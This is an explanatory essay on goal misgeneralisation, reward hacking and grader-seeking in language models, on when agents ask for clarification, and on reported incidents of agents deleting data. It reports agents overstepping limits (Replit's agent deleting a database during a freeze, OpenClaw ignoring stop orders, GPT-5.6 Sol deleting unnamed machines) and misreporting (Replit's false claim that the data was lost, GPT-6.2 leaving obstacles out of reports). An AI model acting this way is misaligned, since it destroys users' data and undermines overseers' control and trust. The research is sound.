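In specification gaming, the stated reward itself is wrong, so an agent can score well while doing the wrong thing. The circling boat scored higher than any boat that raced as intended, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward used to train it. A developer who kept measuring that reward after release could therefore notice the problem, but in most real uses nobody is assigning the reward.

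### Why more examples of the same kind do not help

The table compares two descriptions of success in CoinRun.

| What happens | When | "Get the coin" | "Reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the end, where the coin is | Training | Success | Success |
| The agent falls into lava halfway | Training | Failure | Failure |
| The agent passes the coin and reaches the end | After the coin moves | Failure | Success |
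| The agent takes the coin halfway and stops | After the coin moves | Success | Failure |

Every training level is like one of the first two rows. Another million of them would leave both descriptions standing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made this argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). Bill Hibbard had proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more powerful machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would not mistake these for happy people, since the difference is trivial to spot.

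Yudkowsky answered that the machine need not be fooled. Suppose its examples are photographs of smiles, labelled "yes", and of frowns, cats and a boat, labelled "no". A description that accepts only human smiles fits every example, but so does one that also accepts tiny smiley faces. A machine using the second description could tell a face from a smiley and still accept both. Which description is right depends on what people want, and the photographs convey only part of that.

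The number of descriptions that fit is enormous. If there are n things to sort into "yes" and "no", and the trainer labels k of them, the remaining ones can still go either way, which leaves

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

possible ways to finish the job. With ten files and four labels, that makes 64. Yudkowsky considers black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, of which there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so no set of labelled photographs makes a noticeable dent in the possibilities.

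A learning system therefore has to favour some descriptions over others before it sees any examples, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that rest on simpler features, or bring reward more often, than the real goal, though it is hard to predict which features those will be. When they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour counted for more than shape. But when Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape generally counted for more than colour.

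Brown and Young also found that agents trained to seek one object and then another still favoured features of the first. After giving each unfamiliar object a single score for each agent, they could predict, for about 90% of the pairs they had held back, which object the agent would choose more often. An agent outside its training may therefore follow a fairly consistent preference that nobody chose.

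Hibbard was partly right about recognition, since today's language models are very good at identifying what people count as a smile. But o3's hacks showed that a system can identify the intended class and still act on another.

### New candidates and broken links

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, can take two forms. In one, a new kind of candidate appears. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed. Photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody was on life support then.

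In other cases all the candidates are familiar, but the proxy no longer matches the aim. In CoinRun the coin, the wall and the monsters are the same as before, and only their arrangement has changed. Software that stops when it detects an unfamiliar object might prevent mistakes about new candidates, but it probably wouldn't stop for a coin in the middle of a level.

An ordinary test can also miss a broken link. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a program to find camouflaged tanks. They trained it on half of their 200 photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-back photographs could not reveal this, because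 the weather differed in the same way in them. The makers of a weapon with learned target recognition face the same risk if they test it only on pictures from the collection used to train it.

An agent's own actions can end the conditions that made an object useful in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no points but destroyed a monster on contact. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had experienced stretches without monsters and did not have this problem.

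### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes one answer. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, so the agent should treat the stated reward as evidence of what they want in those situations, rather than as the definition of what they want everywhere.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and there is none in the world she designs for. The robot then reasons as follows:

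1. It considers many rewards that Alice might really have in mind, each a weighted sum of features such as grass, dirt and lava.
2. For each one, it works out how good its behaviour under the stated reward would be in Alice's training world. Call this value V.
3. It assumes that Alice would write the stated reward with a probability proportional to exp(βV), where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.
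4. It plans a route that does well even if the worst of the plausible rewards is the true one.

The training world has no lava, so changing the weight on lava does not change V. The stated reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot has to consider that lava might be terrible.

A made-up example shows why the last step is necessary. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step it takes. The path through the lava takes 4 steps, and the path around it takes 8. Alice's reward gives lava a value of 0, but values of −20 and +20 fit the training world just as well.

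| True value of crossing the lava | Total if the robot goes through | Total if it goes round |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| 0, as Alice wrote | 6 | 2 |
| +20 | 26 | 2 |
| *Average* | *6* | *2* |
| *Worst case* | *−14* | *2* |

A robot that plans for the average case still walks into the lava, even though it represents its own uncertainty. One that plans for the worst case goes around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this second robot would also avoid a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention, because it ignores the possibility that the new thing is good.

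The method can also handle a correlation that breaks after training. In a second test, the robot's two sensors always agreed in training, but later one sensor read some squares as the target and the other read them as grass. A robot that took its reward literally might head for those squares, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

The method works only if the rewards the robot considers include the true one, or something close to it, and a weighted sum of a few features will often be too simple for that. It also did much worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target. Lava had no category, so there was a fair chance that some of it would be classified as target. The robot then had little reason for doubt, because the classification had discarded the difference between lava and target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

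### Staying close to the examples

Another answer is to accept only things that closely resemble the examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, from a website that explained ideas about AI safety, illustrates this with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a class and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several descriptions fit:

| Description | Numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
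| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The last is the safest, but it is a closed list that allows nothing new. A conservative concept is a reasonably simple description that accepts as little as possible beyond the examples, like the one for primes.

Keeping a learned class close to its examples is attractive because the trainer doesn't have to foresee every danger. Suppose a machine learns to make burritos from five safe examples. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a counterexample might teach it to avoid that poison but not ricin. A description that stays close to the five safe burritos could exclude both, along with poisons nobody thought of.

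A result can be close to the examples and still be bad. According to Arbital, a conservative machine designed to produce smiles might accept only real human heads experiencing pleasure, and produce them with existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. A machine that searches hard enough may also find the one dangerous result within a narrow boundary, much as the best of 10,000 runs in the boat race was almost always one in which the boat circled.

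A conservative agent in CoinRun would do little harm but would not be very useful. The narrowest simple description of its successes is "a coin at the right-hand end", so it might not count the moved coin as a goal. A strict target profile has the same drawback. Arbital suggests that the agent could flag anything unlike its examples for the user to check, which makes a cautious agent more useful as long as there are few enough flags for someone to read.

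### Keeping both readings open

*Concept Extrapolation*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, describes a more ambitious aim, which is to extend a concept or goal safely from a narrow training situation to a wider one. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in new places. ACE compared these levels with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at a typical picture of success under each. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward.

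It got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which received no answer and tried to satisfy both readings, got it in 65.42%. Fortune (2023) reported that ACE had learned the correct objective after 50 examples, but according to the paper, the 71.70% result still required a person to choose between two objectives.

That choice took only one bit of information. Producing a short list that contains the right reading is harder, and the paper does not explain in detail how ACE does this because ACE is proprietary. CoinRun is also an easy case because only two readings matter. A tidy-up instruction might have dozens, and the next section considers when it is worth asking about them. The 71.70% result is hard to judge because Armstrong and colleagues did not report how often an agent gets the coin when it has trained with randomly placed coins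 from the start.

### The same failure in language models

Shah and colleagues found an early case in Gopher, a DeepMind language model that had not been trained on rewards. They gave it ten worked examples of sums in which exactly two values were unknown and the computer had to ask for them. When they asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first".

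Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, produced the effect deliberately in an agent that could search the web and run code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems, where it does not. Every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The researchers then put the tag on maths problems:

| Test problems | Searches with the tag | Searches without it |
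|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Harder maths (DeepMath) | 22.6% | 2.7% |

An agent trained without the tags searched in only about 2% of the tagged problems. Accuracy on the school problems was nearly the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so someone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the habit.

The habit formed only around a skill that the agent had learned well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its maths hardly improved. Tags on the maths problems did not lead it to run code needlessly. This fits Langosco and colleagues' proposal that an agent needs robust skills before it can misapply them. A more capable agent is therefore not necessarily safer in this respect. Yang and colleagues almost eliminated the needless searches by having another model judge each use of a tool and subtracting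 half a point for every unnecessary one. This method rewards the agent for its choices as well as its answers, but only for the kind of choice that the developer thought to judge.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They built a small model that behaved about half the time like "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise like "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. Rewarding correct answers to A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, because training had selected Alice's behaviour, which includes refusing them. The researchers designed the model to fail this way, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it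 is.

A more realistic worry concerns the grader, the person or program that scores a model's work in training. If the grader never makes a mistake during training, "do what the developer intends" and "do what the grader rewards" fit every example equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that even then, a model may learn to imitate the grader instead of being honest.

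To find out which description a model has learned, someone has to make the two conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the OpenAI and Apollo Research study mentioned in the last section, did this by training two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while users or the developer prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy wrote in that style:

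grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader dislikes it

A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 points. The trend in o3 described in the last section was specific to the grader. Gaps between other authorities stayed near zero in the same checkpoints, which came from a run without safety training. After another group trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, its average gap on one style rose from 33 to 86 points. Kimi K2.5, trained in the same way, changed much less.

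These figures come from models that had only just learned about the conflict from invented documents, and a coding-style preference is mild. But a late checkpoint's honesty was also much more likely than an early one's to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training against bad behaviour may then change only what the model believes about the grader. If so, each corrected example still fits both descriptions, like another CoinRun level with the coin at the end.

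## A robot with two bowls: when an agent should ask which one

Someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, a plastic one and a metal one that could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot can pick a bowl or ask which one the person means. It will eventually pick the wrong bowl if it never asks, but it is little help if it asks about everything.

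*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called KnowNo for deciding when a robot should ask for help. The user chooses how often the robot has to get a task right, say 85% of the time, and KnowNo calculates how unsure the robot may be before it has to ask.

### From a list of actions to a question

The method has five steps:

1. A language model receives a text listing the objects in view, the person's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave".
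2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
3. The model gets the five options as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. (The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor score, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.)
4. The program drops every option that scores below a threshold.
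5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

A fixed threshold such as 0.5 would not do, because language models are often more confident than they should be. KnowNo sets the threshold from past tasks for which a person has supplied the right answer. Suppose there are N such tasks, the model gave the right answer in task i a score of sᵢ, and the user accepts a share ε of failures. For each task, the program calculates

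κᵢ = 1 − sᵢ

which is large when the model gave the right answer a low score. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that value is q̂, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

In an invented case with 19 past tasks and a target of 85%, k = 20 × 0.85 = 17. The three lowest scores the model gave to a right answer were 0.12, 0.21 and 0.30, so the three largest values of κ are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88, in positions 17, 18 and 19. The threshold is therefore 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For a target of 95%, k is 19 and the threshold falls to 0.12.

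| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other options together | Target 85% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Both bowls remain, so the robot asks | Both remain, so it asks |
| "Place the light bowl in the microwave" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Only the plastic bowl remains, so it acts | Both remain, so it asks |

This works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its κ is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions when the program ranks them all together. So it has a 17 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 17. If it is, the right option stays above the threshold, and the robot either does the right thing or shows the person a list that includes it.

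An unlucky sample of 19 tasks could still produce a threshold that misses the promised rate. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a slightly stricter ε, so that the promised rate holds for 99% of the samples they might have drawn.

### How often the robot succeeded and how often it asked

Simple Set, the natural alternative to KnowNo, uses the same scores but adds options from the highest score down until their total passes a chosen level. Ren and colleagues tuned it to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo, so the fair comparison is how often each asked for help. No Help always takes the highest-scoring option.

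| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | Never |

KnowNo lowered the help rate by 14 percentage points in both tests, but it still asked for help in two thirds of the kitchen tasks. Many of the instructions were deliberately unclear. In a simulation, the help rate was only 18% when the instruction used an odd word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It was 69% when the instruction used "next to" without giving a side, and 79% when it gave a vague number, such as "a few blocks".

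With a worse language model, KnowNo asks more questions but doesn't fail more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain answer letters whatever the options were. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked in 86% of tasks.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers choosing the right plan with the person's help but not carrying it out, which is why the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. It also holds only if the text describes the scene correctly and the person answers correctly. If people answered one question in 20 wrongly, the success rate of a robot that asks in 67% of tasks could fall by about three percentage points.

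The promised rate is also an average over all tasks. A robot could handle nearly every request for a drink correctly, often choose the wrong bowl, and still reach 85%. The rate counts every failure equally, whether the result is a wrong drink or a burning microwave.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that new tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. If the robot moves from a kitchen with two bowls to a canteen with twenty, the model will probably give right answers lower scores, and more than 15% of them may fall below the old threshold. This is a distribution shift, as when the coin moved in CoinRun, and the method does not detect it. The robot might ask less often than it should, because a wrong option can be the only one above the threshold.

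The remedy is to collect and label new tasks, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. A robot's actions also change what it sees next, so for longer jobs Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences of steps. They scored each sequence by the lowest score the right answer received at any step.

### "The bowl" and "a bowl"

Someone who says "the bowl" usually has a particular one in mind, which Donnellan calls the referential use of a description. The agent needs to ask which one only in this case, because someone who says "put a bowl in the microwave" may be happy with any microwave-safe bowl.

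Ren and colleagues included tasks of the second kind, such as "Bring me a cola" with both Coke and Pepsi on the counter. For these tasks they changed the calibration so that the remaining options should include at least one acceptable choice, but they kept the rule for asking. So a robot left with Coke and Pepsi asks which one to bring, even though either would do. Some of the questions in the kitchen test were probably of this kind.

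A better rule would compare the possible meanings of the instruction. Let I₁, I₂ and so on be the sets of actions that would satisfy each plausible meaning. The robot needs to ask only if no available action belongs to all of them:

I₁ ∩ I₂ ∩ … = ∅

"A cola" has one plausible meaning, which either of two drinks satisfies, while "the bowl" has two plausible meanings, and no bowl satisfies both. The robot may be able to rule out the metal bowl without asking, since few people want metal in a microwave. The hard part is listing the possible meanings, and grammar is only a rough guide to them.

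### Coding agents with the details removed

Software tasks rarely come with a short list of options. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the researchers took 500 well-described problems from real software projects and had a language model shorten them, removing details such as error messages and code samples. A second model had the full text and played the user. Agents almost never asked it anything unless their prompt mentioned questions. The researchers then gave agents either version of a problem, with varying encouragement to ask:

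| Model | Encouragement | Shortened problems where it failed to ask | Complete problems where it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mild | 44% | 8% |
| | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mild | 81% | 0% |
| | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mild | 57% | 46% |
| | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement helped Sonnet 4 tell the two versions apart, but led Llama to ask about nearly everything. These figures include only questions asked in an agent's first three turns.

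The answers helped. When the prompt required the models to ask questions, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama reached 54% of its own. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and learned nearly as much as Qwen did from six. It looked through the code first and asked about what it could not find there. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

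An agent can see some gaps in a request only after it has started work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks with three to five gaps each for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that never says how quick. When they took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

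| Model | Task | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| | Software repair | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| | Software repair | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The falls are so steep partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 90% chance of asking about each gap would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only 66% of the time.

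Trinh and colleagues also penalise pointless questions. If P is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap and R is the share of gaps it asks about, its score is

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a precision (P) of 8% and a recall (R) of 80%, so it scores only 14.5%. Training a smaller model to raise a version of this score improved both its questions and its success rate, so developers can train agents to ask better questions.

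More recent models still depend heavily on answers to their questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software jobs for which clients on the freelance site Upwork had paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of jobs without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% with the complete requirements. Among the nine models that asked questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%. The instructions told every agent to clarify important details, so these results don't show how readily an agent would ask without being told to.

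### What the newest agents do by default

Coding products have ways for an agent to ask the user questions. Trinh and colleagues mention a question tool in Claude Code and interactive modes in Codex and Cursor. But the newest models seldom ask unprompted. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 different people, who phrased 74 web tasks in their own words and often left out details. Agents could ask up to five questions. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and the other seven models in 5% or fewer. Across all tasks, only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had omitted.

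Phone agents also ask too little. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details an agent could find in a user's history from those only the user knows. By default, the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Some phone agents have no way to ask. *AmbiBench* (2026) reports that one of these, AutoGLM, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones.

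Whether a model asks also depends on the software around it. Ji and colleagues, whose experiment with increasingly vague references appears in the first section, found that the same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option.

An agent that doesn't ask can still choose correctly, so the problem is easy to miss. For *EgoUseBench* (2026), reviewers examined successful runs by agents that had to pick out an item the user wanted. In 55 of 64 successes by three of the models, the agent chose while at least two items were still plausible. An answer from the user had settled the choice in only three of the 64. One model, Terra, succeeded in 23 of its 28 runs, which is better than chance between two items, so it may have used hints that the reviewers did not consider decisive. But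 judging only by the result would give a correct guess the same credit as a well-chosen question.

### The price of a question

Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of the question:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance of guessing wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the loss from asking. Suppose a question takes half a minute of the user's time and the robot has a 15% chance of being wrong. If swapping a wrong drink takes two minutes, guessing loses 0.3 minutes on average, so the robot should guess. If a wrong guess ruins a microwave and causes 300 minutes of trouble, guessing loses 45 minutes on average, so the robot should ask. KnowNo would treat the two cases alike, because its threshold does not include L.

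Language-model agents may have a similar weakness. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have spread through a shared system and been impossible to undo. Stronger models may weigh the harm better.

The cost c depends on what the agent asks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When one conversation had more questions, they found it more tiring overall in only 62.5% of their answers. Questions that were not worth asking tired them more than long ones did. With only two annotators, the evidence is modest, but it suggests that capping the number of questions would be a crude way to protect users.

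Asking can also cause delay, especially when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, or search for the missing detail itself, which leaves the person free to help with other tasks. Asking everything at the start would avoid later interruptions. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Trinh and colleagues' database test suggests that an agent may not be able to foresee the ones that came up later.

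Asking can also fail to help. When *PersonaCUABench* forced GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting, its completion rate on the rephrased tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, it fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users replied with new constraints. The automatic check still used the original instruction, so agents may have lost some of those points for doing what the user had just asked. Missing information was also a smaller problem here than in *SWE-Clar*. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent had tried to meet the user's stated requirements and got at least one wrong.

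Finally, users may answer without reading, as some Claude Code users may when they approve permission prompts. "Plastic or metal?" is harder to approve by reflex because "yes" doesn't answer it. But a user in a hurry can still pick the first option on the list, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes that users don't do this.

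## Agents told to tidy up: deleted mail, files and databases

Asking the user first helps only if the agent waits for the answer. In two widely reported cases, users had told an agent to show them its plans first, but it went ahead and deleted things they wanted to keep.

### The database behind a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. The agent still deleted his live database, which held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

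The agent was still developing the application but had access to the production database, which real users depend on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

SFist (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and had disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent's account is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a fluent apology for almost any complaint, and people who apologise often say they panicked.

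The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and got the data back, Vanlightly writes. The Stack points out that Replit described rollback in its documentation as covering database changes.

### An instruction lost along the way

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her Mac mini, where it could execute commands on her email accounts. It performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, TechBriefly (2026) reports. In February 2026 it was archiving old mail in some of her accounts, according to 3DTested, when she asked it to check another inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete". She added "don't action until I tell you to".

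The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of what happened next. In one command, OpenClaw tried to trash "EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", about a week earlier, except for messages on a keep list. A later note reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed its processes. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. If the commands only moved them to the trash, as the wording suggests, she could probably restore them.

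Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results there had not shown whether the instruction would survive it.

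The agent gave a different account. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes it as telling her, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." That sounds like disobedience rather than forgetting, but Yue had just told the agent what it had done wrong, and it may only have been agreeing with her. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new orders to stop. Perhaps it didn't process them until it had finished a series of commands.

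### Three machines that nobody named

An agent can act on the wrong items even when the user names the right ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of a family of models, describes a case from inside the company. A user authorised the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol looked for those names in one place, didn't find them, and cleaned up machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed active processes and removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and stopped when the user objected.

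OpenAI says such behaviour occurs because the model is eager to finish the task and treats anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It saw severe cases more often with Sol than with the previous model, though they were still rare.

Two developers also reported losses soon after Sol's release in July 2026. According to Hyrax's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Deleting Production Data* (2026), both had given Sol full access, a mode without the usual approvals or restrictions. Hyrax sells code-scanning software, so it has an interest in the subject, but its account draws on press reports.

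- Bruno Lemos lost the production database of a side project. Sol explained that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Tests of this kind often empty a database before they start, on the assumption that it holds only test data.
- Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files in his home directory, after Sol mishandled the variable that stands for that directory and ran a deletion command on the whole of it. OpenAI confirmed the bug and fixed it.

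### Sorting the cases

Only Yue's case clearly depends on a class description, and she didn't write it. She asked the agent to suggest what to delete and wait for her decision. After the instruction to wait disappeared, the agent wrote the description ("older than Feb 15"), tested the messages against it and deleted the matches without anyone confirming them. A message's age is a poor guide to whether it is unwanted, but using it would have done no harm if the agent had only suggested deletions.

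In Lemkin's case, the agent disregarded a prohibition. He had not asked it to clear out "old" or "unused" records, so a better definition of either word would not have helped. Even if a freeze can be said to describe a class of forbidden actions, deleting the whole database clearly belongs to that class.

The user in OpenAI's case had given a closed list, and Sol substituted other items when it could not find the ones listed. A technical error deleted Shumer's files, much as in the earlier case of the file named "~". Lemos's loss may be closer to a class error if Sol mistook his database for a disposable one, but his screenshot doesn't show whether Sol considered if it was disposable.

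### Why deletion is hard to delegate

Whether a file is "unused" depends partly on who may need it. An agent can see that nobody has opened a folder of receipts for three years, but not that the tax office may ask for them next spring. A file is needed if even one person has a good reason to keep it, so the agent would have to rule out every possible user to establish that it is unused. Often no single person knows everyone who relies on a file.

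The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. Keeping an unwanted email wastes a little storage, while deleting a needed one may lose a contract. Suppose a wrong deletion is 100 times as costly as a wrong decision to keep something. If p is the chance that somebody needs the item, deleting it makes sense only when

100 × p < 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be below about 1%. An agent that is 95% sure should leave the item alone.

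Small risks also add up over a large class. If an agent deletes 200 emails and each has an independent 1% chance of being needed, it will delete two needed emails on average. The chance that it deletes at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The user may not notice for months, because nothing in the inbox shows that an email is missing.

### What developers test

OpenAI has published results from two kinds of test. In the first, a coding agent has to complete a job without overwriting changes and data that the testers have planted as the user's own. In the second, reported in OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, agents work in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, and testers count destructive actions.

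| Model | Coding test: avoided overwriting | Office test: destructive actions | Office test with a confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI had relied on extra cautious prompts to protect data in earlier models. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without them. But Sol both avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly in only 44% of the coding tests, the same as GPT-5.5.

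The confirmation policy specifies when a model must stop and get the user's approval. With the policy in place, no model took a destructive action in the tests, which is encouraging because users get this policy by default. But destructive actions could still occur in use. If the true rate were one in 200, a run of 200 tests would show none about 37% of the time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If an agent cannot find machine 1 and deletes another machine instead, the user needs to know that while the deleted machine can still be recovered.

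Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 says the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". According to the card, analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it is aware of the transgression as it acts. If so, prohibiting such actions more clearly may not be enough, and making them impossible would be safer.

### One clean-up job and four remedies

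An invented job shows what the practical remedies can do. On 5 November an engineer tells an agent to "delete the unused test databases". The agent looks for databases with "test" in the name that nobody has connected to for 30 days, and finds eight. Nobody needs five of them. The other three are:

- *ab-test-results*, which sits on the live server and holds the results of a trial with real customers
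- *test-import*, which belongs to a colleague who is on leave until 20 November
- *test-billing*, which the accountants last used on 1 October and will need again on 2 January. The engineer doesn't know this.

The table gives the likely result of using each remedy alone.

| Remedy | *ab-test-results* | *test-import* | *test-billing* | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
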